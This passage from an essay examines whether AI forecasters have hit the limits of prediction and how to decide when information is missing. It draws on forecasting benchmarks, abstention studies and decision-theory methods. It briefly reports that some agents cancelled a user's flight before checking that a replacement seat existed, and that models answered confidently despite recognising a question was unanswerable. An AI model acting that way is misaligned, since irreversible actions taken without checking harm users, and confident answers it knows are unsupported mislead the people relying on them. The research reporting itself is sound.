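In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala responds to arguments like Lawrence's by arguing that prediction can have a real limit that people are nowhere near. He draws on the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The organisers called the most accurate volunteers *superforecasters*. According to Sotala, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away. The Hindustan Times cites a related result from the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who measured how well people distinguish events that will happen from events that won't. On that measure, superforecasters did as well at 300 days as regular forecasters did at 60.

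These results are hard to reconcile with errors that grow as fast as they do in a chaotic system. If errors in people's picture of world politics doubled every month, a forecaster would need a starting picture about 256 times as accurate as other people's to predict 300 days ahead as well as they do at 60. Superforecasters worked mostly from public news, and Sotala notes that some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Either the errors grow much more slowly than that, or ordinary forecasters made poor use of what they knew.

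Forecasters in teams also beat similarly trained individuals, by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. (The project used Brier's original scale, so these figures are half as large on the modern one.) Sharing information can lower both the floor and the approximation error, but most of what team members shared was available to anyone who looked for it.

Sotala expects AI to predict better than people can because human mental simulations are small. He cites research suggesting that they handle about three causal factors and six steps, whereas a computer model can include thousands of variables. But extra variables help only if the modeller knows something about their values and how they interact. Without that knowledge, the larger model may be more detailed but still wrong.

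He also notes that superforecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%, and suggests that weighing more considerations might allow even finer forecasts. Finer numbers alone would improve accuracy very little, because rounding a well-calibrated forecaster's numbers to the nearest 5% adds only about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score. A large improvement would have to come from questions on which superforecasters are wrong by much more than a few percentage points.

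Sotala himself says the size of AI's potential advantage is unclear. The tournaments show that most participants forecast far less accurately than is possible, but they can't show how much more accurate than the superforecasters a forecaster could be, because no participant outperformed them.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions, called *dataset questions*, come from series such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half, *market questions*, come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and many are about one-off events.

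Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Superforecasters scored about 0.08, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, models would match superforecasters in a little over a year and reach a perfect score of zero about five years later. A perfect score is impossible if the questions have any irreducible error, so progress has to slow at some point. If superforecasters are already close to the best achievable score, it should slow soon after models match them.

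By July 2026 some AI models had apparently become as accurate as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The best came from Cassi AI, and xAI and Google DeepMind also had entries at this level. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time if the two sides were equally accurate. For the other entries it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not find a difference, but that does not prove there is none.

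AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because looking up figures and working out base rates helps on those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its success reflects both more information and more computation, and we can't tell from the ranking how much each contributed.

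The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have known answers. The AI entries answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, giving the superforecasters an advantage of about 0.017.

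The adjustment seems reasonably fair to the two sets of questions. Dominus found that correcting for how certain the market was about each question changed the superforecasters' advantage by less than 0.001. But the adjustment assumes that market prices are equally accurate in different years. Prediction markets now have many AI traders, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If those traders have made prices more accurate, an AI system in 2026 has to be better than a superforecaster was in 2024 to beat the market by the same margin.

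The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and says its results are more consistent with AI matching human forecasters than with AI beating them. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournaments, disputes the parity claim. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a single snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams do better. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI has matched the best that people can do. It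 is also directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about people working in teams.

The company also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. It would prefer the kind of questions its clients ask, about new risks with little data. It says it has not found that AI matches superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

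*Not So Fast* also describes a Financial Times test of US interest rate forecasts that began in November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But saying 100% instead of 92% on a question like that improves the Brier score by only about 0.006. Showing that superforecasters have a lasting advantage would take many more rate decisions, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year.

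### Beating the market price

The Financial Times result raises doubt about scores on market questions in general. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each of these questions, so a model can get a respectable score by repeating what traders have already worked out. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus estimates how much the price helps by comparing runs in which ForecastBench's own basic models answered the same questions with and without it. Scores are on the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and someone who always says 50% gets 50.

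| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the basic models did little better than a coin flip. With it they did much better, but their predictions were still less accurate than the price itself. Some of their error is therefore approximation error, since the price was among their inputs and copying it would have given better predictions. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

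Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. The price significantly outperformed 442 of them, and none did significantly better than the price once he corrected for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 in Brier score (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks these two results should be read without the correction because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for coming top on largely the same questions.

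Dominus describes the losing entries as doing worse than the price they were given in the prompt, but his main test compares them with the price on the day the forecast was due, ten days later. The newer price is harder to beat. Across 3,175 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older price (lower is better). When Dominus compared published scores with the older price, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries did better than copying it, at least before allowing for luck. The newer price is a fair standard for systems that can search the web, but the result doesn't show that no system can improve on the price in the prompt.

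The ten days of news and trading between the two prices improved accuracy by about 0.008. The advantages of Cassi's system and the superforecasters differed by less, about 0.005, so small differences in when forecasters get their information could matter more than differences in skill.

Forecasters could in principle be more accurate than a market price, because the price is itself a forecast that traders produce together and it can contain errors. Some AI companies say they find such errors. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi has grown by 6% since June from an initial $100,000, and a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Someone making only fair bets would have at most one chance in about 55,000 of matching the developer's result. Millions of people use these markets, so a few such fortunes could still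 arise by luck, though few users would bet so aggressively. Even skilful trading profits might come from reacting to news faster than other traders, which doesn't require better forecasts of events months away.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds regular contests in which AI systems and people answer the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Metaculus published uncertainty ranges for the first five contests.

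| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin". That fairly describes most of the early contests but not spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. The improvement since spring was also not statistically significant (p = 0.784). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

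These contests are fairer than ForecastBench because both sides answer the same questions, but they cannot detect small differences. The range for the spring result extends about 3.6 points on either side. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take roughly thirteen times as many questions.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the best AI system in the spring cup came third. It belonged to Preseen, a company de Neufville works with. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup. Humans had held second and third sixteen days earlier, so the exact order was probably partly due to luck. Forecasters also score higher the longer they are close to the right answer, which helps a bot that can check the news on every question every day. The Hindustan Times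 points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

### Two explanations for a tie

AI systems and top human forecasters are therefore about level on short-range questions. Both may have reached the limit of what can be predicted from public information. Alternatively, that limit may be much higher, and AI may be passing the human level as it continues to improve.

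Comparing scores can't show which of these explanations is right, because two forecasters with the same information have the same irreducible error, which cancels out in the comparison. They will tie whether their approximation errors are both 0.001 or both 0.05.

Top human forecasters and AI systems may be equally accurate at forecasting AI progress, yet well short of the best possible accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both have repeatedly underestimated this progress. The author counts among their failures the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 to AI solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. One surprise at 5% is weak evidence of a mistake, and some experts told the author that the surprises of several years may have a common cause. But if forecasters do share a bias, they can score equally well while all making the same error.

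If AI systems begin to beat new teams of superforecasters by a growing margin over the next few years, using the same public information, then people were not at the ceiling and Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. So far, AI systems have only matched superforecasters, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If the scores stay level, that will be weaker evidence for a ceiling, because AI progress could have stalled for other reasons.

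Developers could learn more from the two-step test described earlier, which varies computation and information separately. They already rerun bots on past questions using snapshots of old data. People can't be retested this way because they remember what happened. If a bot's score stayed the same with ten times as much computation but improved with private data, the bot was probably already forecasting about as well as public information allows. The test works only if the model's training data contain nothing from after the snapshot.

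Nobody has published a clean version of this test for the leading systems. Mantic, an AI forecasting company, gives its bot paywalled data, and The Straits Times credits AI's rise partly to private data. Yet expensive data were not decisive in the September cup. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The bots may have scored similarly despite such different budgets because they rely on similar language models and could share those models' mistakes, just as the teams that predicted teenagers' grades all used data on the same families.

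Comparing the forecasts question by question would also help. If people and AI had both reached the ceiling for the same information, they would give the same probability on every question. If they disagree, averaging their forecasts must help. For two forecasts q₁ and q₂ and an outcome y,

((q₁ + q₂)/2 − y)² = ½(q₁ − y)² + ½(q₂ − y)² − ¼(q₁ − q₂)²

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast. The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the two separate scores, and the last term is the improvement. If two equally accurate forecasters typically disagree by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts beats both by 0.01, so someone who sees both forecasts can improve on them by at least that much. Agreement would be weaker evidence of how much room is left, because both might have copied the same market price. The range of uncertainty in the Metaculus contests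 was much narrower in 2026 than before, perhaps because bots and professionals had begun to give more similar answers, though a change in the questions could have the same effect.

Replaying a game can directly measure how far forecasters are from the best possible score. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study how well AI predicts the effects of changes. Researchers can save a game and replay it from the same point many times. If one side wins 280 of 400 replays, its chance of winning is about 70%, give or take a few points, and the irreducible error for a forecaster who sees the whole position is about 0.21. If the forecaster's average error over many similar positions is higher than that, the excess is approximation error. Real politics can't be replayed, so the result might not carry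 over, but it would show whether forecasters who tie with each other are also close to the limit.

### Longer horizons and conditional questions

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead. AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

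AI may not match top human forecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before the article. Experts consulted for the article said AI was improving but was probably still worse than top superforecasters. If people do better with the same information, AI still has approximation error to remove.

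The limit on accuracy is probably lower for long-range questions, because more of the facts that decide them do not exist yet. In the extreme case, a forecaster can do no better than quote a base rate, which would leave little room to improve on people who already know it. However, people may also be further from the limit on these questions, because they rarely find out whether their methods work. Someone who makes twenty-year forecasts might see the results of one or two rounds in a career. Sotala cites a study of expertise by James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, who get quick and regular feedback, were among the experts who performed well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers were among those who performed badly.

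Researchers could get results sooner by training an AI on data with no information about recent decades and having it forecast them, an experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes as the ideal. They would have to remove every trace of later events from the training data. Much less text survives from before the internet, so the model would also have less training data than today's systems, and it could score poorly for that reason even if those decades were predictable.

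## How to decide when more thinking cannot supply what is missing

People and AI systems often have to act on forecasts that they can't improve in time. Suppose a company can launch a product that is equally likely to earn $100,000 or lose $80,000, or hold it back and earn nothing. Launching earns $10,000 on average (½ × $100,000 − ½ × $80,000), so a company that cares only about average profit should launch. An AI adviser could simulate the launch a million times with the same odds and get an average very close to $10,000, but the company would still know no more about whether this product will succeed.

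### What a missing fact is worth

If the company knew the result in advance, it would launch only when the product would succeed. It would earn 100 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 50. The *value of perfect information* is 50 minus 10, or 40, so the company should never pay more than that for research into this question.

Real research is rarely perfect, so suppose a market test gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a favourable result, the product has an 80% chance of success, and launching is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64. After an unfavourable result, launching is worth −44, so the company does not launch and gets 0. The two results are equally likely, so the company can expect 32 with the test, and the test is worth up to 22.

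Information has value for a decision only if it could change what someone does, so a test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing here. After an unfavourable result, the product still has a 45% chance of success and launching is still worth 1, so the company would launch whatever the result. The test still improves the forecast, lowering the best expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2475.

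*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a candy maker with some out-of-date ingredient prices. The best blend at today's prices earns $2,800. If only the glucose syrup price were out of date, the maker would expect to earn $3,250 but would still choose the best blend. Learning the current price would correct the forecast without improving the decision. If only the maltose price were out of date, the maker would expect to earn $5,110 and would choose the wrong blend, so that price is worth asking about.

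The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can question its user. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that books flights and can guess some of a traveller's preferences from past trips. Asking about every preference would annoy the traveller, but asking about none could lead to the wrong ticket. The agent should ask a question when the expected improvement in the booking outweighs the trouble of answering. The paper credits this reasoning to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

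Extra thinking also has value when something remains to be worked out. If the company hadn't yet analysed its old sales records, a day of calculation might change its odds as much as a market test would. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) distinguish three things an agent can do before a decision: acquire missing evidence, transform the evidence it has, and probe a system to see how it responds. Computation alone can only transform evidence, so an agent has to recognise when it has run out of useful calculations and needs to acquire evidence or probe the system.

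### Questions with a fact removed

Many AI systems are bad at recognising when more thinking cannot supply what is missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. The correct response was to point out the gap or ask for the number. The researchers compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

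| Model | Tokens written, complete problem | Tokens written, number missing | Share of incomplete problems on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

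Most of the reasoning models in the test wrote far more when a number was missing, yet they declined to answer less often than the ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 was asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information. It wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing, but it declined to answer slightly more often than any of the ordinary models. A model can therefore reason at length and still recognise that it lacks the information to answer.

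*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test of 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false assumption, some have answers that nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average.

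They also varied how long one of the reasoning models, s1.1, could think, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More thinking improved its answers to solvable problems. On unsolvable ones, its abstention rate stayed flat in one set of maths problems and fell in another. The other reasoning model showed the same trend, while the results for o1 were mixed. (A smaller language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it was right 88% of the time in a check against human labels, so small differences between models mean little.)

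No amount of thinking could have supplied the dog's weight. But a model should be able to work out from the question that the weight is missing, and more thinking should help it do so. If it fails, the cause is approximation error, which better training could remove.

The way developers reward models may be part of the cause. If a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers its expected score. If it instead loses three points for a wrong answer, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers are responsible, and one of their experiments supports this. They tested a model after each stage of its training, and it got worse at abstaining after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. They also found that the model often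 expressed doubt in its written reasoning but then gave a confident answer. Instructing models to abstain in such cases helped.

### Knowing what to ask

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could identify the fact they needed. Each problem lacked at most one fact, and the model had to choose from a list the question that would supply it. For example, working out how many eggs Janet has after eating one requires knowing how many she started with. The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school maths but less than half the time on logic and planning problems.

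A simple program that searched up to five steps deep found the right question in 81% of the logic problems and 27% of the planning problems. Searching up to ten steps deep raised those rates to 99.8% and 94%. Computation can therefore be very good at identifying which fact is missing, even though it can't supply that fact.

Solving problems and knowing what to ask also appear to be partly separate skills. When the researchers counted only the logic problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, the model chose the right question about as often as it did across all the problems.

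Newer models still often fail to abstain when a question is missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. That paper and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) both found that models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

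Mistakes can be more serious when an AI system takes actions as well as answering questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but stop or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random can expect to get at most 25% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. In one task, which asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled the flight before discovering that there was no suitable seat.

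*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on office tasks with incomplete instructions and let them ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent doesn't need to ask about gaps that don't affect the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's time and bring in irrelevant details that offset any benefit.

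Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter. They hid several facts in each of 43 planning tasks, such as routing deliveries and scheduling staff, and used an optimization program to find which ones could change the best plan. In one task, the rule that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 matters, but a similar rule for vehicle 2 doesn't, because the best plan already satisfies it. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that did not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

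In one respect, this test is harder than many real conversations, because the person with the facts answers only specific questions. A sensible planner would ask a dispatcher "Is there anything else I should know?", but the agent can't. Real people also leave things out, though. After a wrong plan, 43% of human participants' replies omitted the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies.

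How much asking can help also depends on what is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an agent's goal would raise its success rate by about 15 percentage points but would do little to stop it from breaking constraints.

Developers can train models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with only a written instruction to clarify either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to be useful. They propose rewarding a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This reward is close to the value of information, but it measures improvement in the answer rather than in a later decision. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to waste less thinking also makes them better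 at abstaining.

### Dangers that nobody listed

In all these tests the researchers knew what was missing. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) examine events that an AI system's designers never thought of. They focus on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that the system will operate in the same world it trained in. They argue that training hard under this assumption can make a system more fragile, because it learns to rely on the assumption.

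Suppose a system has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then encounters an unknown species whose measurements fall between those of several edible ones. A neural network may well classify it as edible, but a sensible person wouldn't eat it. Lehman and colleagues also give the example of aircraft fuel. Carrying only enough to reach the destination is slightly cheaper, but spare fuel helps in many emergencies, including ones nobody has foreseen.

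Lehman and colleagues contrast this with biological evolution. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast water in the 1980s and thrived there, although nothing in their history had prepared them for North America. Evolution keeps producing different organisms, and the ones that can't cope with new conditions die out. They think machine learning should make more use of this variation and filtering, instead of training one system on every danger its designers can anticipate.

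Lehman and colleagues answer several objections. One is the economist Milton Friedman's view that we may treat people as if they had a probability for every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating the year people would invent graphics chips. Others expect larger models with more data to generalise to new situations. Lehman and colleagues accept that scale has been very powerful, but point out that large models still fail in surprising ways. They also doubt *meta-learning*, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, because the designers still choose the range of tasks.

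Probability can still be the right tool for the mushroom case. If a meal is worth 1 and death is worth −1,000, an agent that maximises expected value should refuse any mushroom with more than about a 0.1% chance of being deadly. It will choose correctly if its probability reflects how unfamiliar the mushroom is. Lehman and colleagues' stronger point is that standard training doesn't guarantee that the probability will reflect this. They add that even a system that recognises a situation as new may not know what to do about it.

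The evolutionary comparison also leaves out the failures. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and many animals and plants that reach a new continent never establish themselves there. Evolution makes life as a whole robust by letting individual lineages fail, which is a poor model for the only control system in a power station. Each generation's exposure to the actual environment also provides new information, so evolution is not an example of computation overcoming missing information.

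*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) shows that the mathematics of reinforcement learning can include unknown odds. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two slot machines. On each turn, the first machine's chance of paying out can be anything from 30% to 70%, and the second's anything from 40% to 80%. Nobody tells the agent how the chances are set. The agent compares the worst case for each machine, 30% and 40%, and chooses the second.

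The agent keeps choosing the second machine even if the first one pays out more often, because whatever controls the machines could lower the first one's chance as soon as the agent switched. If the chances are actually steady at 70% and 40%, this caution lowers the agent's chance of a payout by 30 percentage points on every turn. The designers must supply the two ranges, so the method can handle unknown odds but not a danger that nobody has listed.

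### Choosing without odds

Worst-case reasoning is only one way to choose when nobody can give the odds. Suppose a farming region has to decide what to plant for the coming decades, and nobody knows whether its climate will become wetter, stay the same or become drier. The payoffs are as follows.

| Plan | Wetter | Same | Drier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 100 | 20 | −50 | 130 |
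| Mixed crops | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Millet | 0 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

The plan with the best expected value depends on the odds. If the three climates are equally likely, mixed crops are best, with an average of 50. If a wetter climate has an 80% chance and the others have 10% each, rice is best, with an average of 77. Swapping the chances of the wetter and drier climates makes millet best, with an average of 70. Experts who disagree about the odds will therefore recommend different crops.

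The *regret* of a plan in a given future is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future. If the climate becomes drier, for example, the region would get 80 from millet and −50 from rice, so the regret for rice is 130. The *minimax regret* rule, which Tang and colleagues credit to Leonard Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, and it can be applied without assigning odds to the futures. Here that plan is mixed crops, whose regret is never more than 40.

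Cautious rules can lead to different choices. In the product launch, holding back has the better worst case, because launching could lose 80. But launching is the better choice under minimax regret, because the company could miss a gain of 100 by holding back, while the most it could regret about launching is the loss of 80.

Tang and colleagues use minimax regret to measure the value of information about a hidden fact without needing its probability. For each fact, they compare the planning problems with and without it, and find the single plan with the smallest worst-case regret across both. If one plan is best either way, that regret is zero and there is no need to ask about the fact.

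The rule has a serious weakness, because the choice can depend on a plan nobody would choose. Suppose someone suggests date palms, with payoffs of −100, 0 and 180. The best payoff in a drier climate is now 180, so the largest regret for mixed crops rises to 140, while the largest regret for millet stays at 100. Millet therefore becomes the choice, even though the payoffs from the original crops have not changed and nobody would plant dates, which have a largest regret of 200.

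Adding a future can have the same effect. Suppose a plant disease could reduce the payoffs from rice, mixed crops and millet to 30, −80 and 20. Without the date palms on the list, mixed crops would then have a largest regret of 110, and the choice would again switch to millet. The disease changes the decision even if its chance is one in a million, because minimax regret does not use probabilities.

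### Searching for futures that break a plan

*Robust decision-making*, a method that Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, makes better use of a computer under deep uncertainty than traditional analysis does. It starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails, instead of predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it.

1. The people involved agree on what counts as success, list some possible plans and identify the inputs they are unsure about. For a water agency, these might include rainfall, population growth and the cost of new pipes.
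2. A computer runs each plan through thousands of combinations of these inputs. Each run shows what would happen under one set of assumptions, and is not a prediction.
3. A search program looks for a simple description of the runs in which a plan fails. It might find that most failures occur when rainfall drops by more than 10% and demand rises by more than 20%.
4. The agency decides how seriously to take that combination and tries to improve the plan. It could buy land for a recycling plant now and build the plant only if the river falls below a certain level. The improved plan then goes through the same runs.

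The method narrows the disagreement about odds to the part that affects the choice. In the farming example, if the chance of an unchanged climate is 20%, rice has the highest expected value only when the chance of a wetter climate is above 60%. Two experts who put the chance of a wetter climate at 20% and 45% may never agree on a single number, but they can stop arguing about whether to plant rice because both estimates are below 60%.

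More computing power lets analysts test more plans under more combinations of conditions, which can expose weaknesses that no analyst would have noticed. But more runs cannot reveal a plan's vulnerability to something the model leaves out, such as contamination of the river. A plan can also look robust because analysts chose ranges that exclude the most extreme droughts.

People with different concerns can add new futures and plans in each round of the method, which helps, but nobody can tell from the results whether the list is complete. A Bayesian might also object that choosing which droughts to include is a hidden judgement about how likely they are, and this is largely true. But people may find it easier to agree that a drought is worth testing than to agree on its probability.

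Caution can also leave people worse off. If a wetter climate really does have an 80% chance, the region loses 20 on average by planting mixed crops instead of rice. An agency that prepares for every drought it can imagine may have no money left for hospitals. When good records supply reliable odds, it is usually better to choose the plan with the highest expected value. Robust methods are most useful when the odds are in serious doubt, the situation is too complicated to think through unaided, and there are several plans to choose from.

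### Influence without long-range prediction

The plans so far have mostly been fixed in advance, but an agent that can act more than once has other ways to cope with missing information. The company could launch in one small town first, on a tenth of the full scale. If this reliably shows how the full launch would go, the company earns 100 half the time and loses only 8 the other half, for an average of 46. That is nearly as good as having perfect information, and it doesn't require the company to predict the result. Waiting can also work if the answer will arrive on its own. If the company could learn the result by waiting a year at a cost of 5, waiting would be worth 45.

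An agent can also adjust its actions as events unfold. Few people can predict which way a broom standing on its handle will fall, but most can balance one on a hand for a while by watching it tilt and moving the hand. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast.

The doubling map shows how much difference feedback can make. Predicting the number 1,000 steps ahead requires about 300 decimal digits of the starting value. But a controller that can measure the number to within 0.001 and nudge it at every step can keep it close to a chosen path indefinitely. Each nudge brings the number within 0.001 of the path. The next step doubles that error to at most 0.002, and the controller corrects it with another nudge, never larger than 0.003. The controller still needs new information at every step, but it doesn't need all the digits at the start.

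People also make their surroundings more regular so that they have less to predict. A grower who builds a greenhouse no longer needs to know the date of the last frost. Railway tracks remove most of the uncertainty about where a train will go. A crane driver can move a standard shipping container without knowing what is inside it.

Heninger and Johnson are right that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could foresee, but an AI system with many sensors and fast reactions could have a great deal of influence while forecasting only a little way ahead. Even if it couldn't predict next month's weather, it could still build shelters, store food and respond to each storm as it forms. Computing power helps more with such responses than with long-range prediction, because the system has to work out each one in time to act on it.

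Feedback doesn't remove the need for information, however. Someone who doesn't know how a chaotic system works can change its future with a small push, but can't choose what the change will be. The controller also needs a way to act on the system. Accurate measurements of a hurricane don't help anyone steer it if no machine is strong enough to push it. People who oppose an agent's plans can deliberately behave unpredictably, which makes them harder to control than inanimate objects.

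Feedback can fail if it arrives too late. If the controller of the doubling map receives each measurement ten steps late, the error of 0.001 has doubled ten times and covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the measurement no longer shows which way to push. Burying nuclear waste has the same problem over a much longer time, because a container might leak centuries after the engineers who chose it have died.

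Feedback is also of little use if the first mistake does permanent damage. In Tang and colleagues' study, an AI agent planned for human participants, and 33% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. After the participants rejected bad plans and the agent revised them up to twice, the figure fell to 8%. This worked because the participants rejected the plans before anyone drove the routes. The agent that cancelled a flight before looking for another seat got its feedback too late. It could have avoided the problem by checking for a seat first, which is easy to reverse.

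Some choices have no reversible first step. A government that releases a self-spreading genetic change into wild mosquitoes can't be sure of recalling it. Laboratory and cage experiments can supply some of the missing facts, but they can't show how the change will behave in every wild population. Making surroundings more regular can create a new danger. A country that plants a single variety of potato has more predictable harvests until a disease arrives that the variety can't resist.
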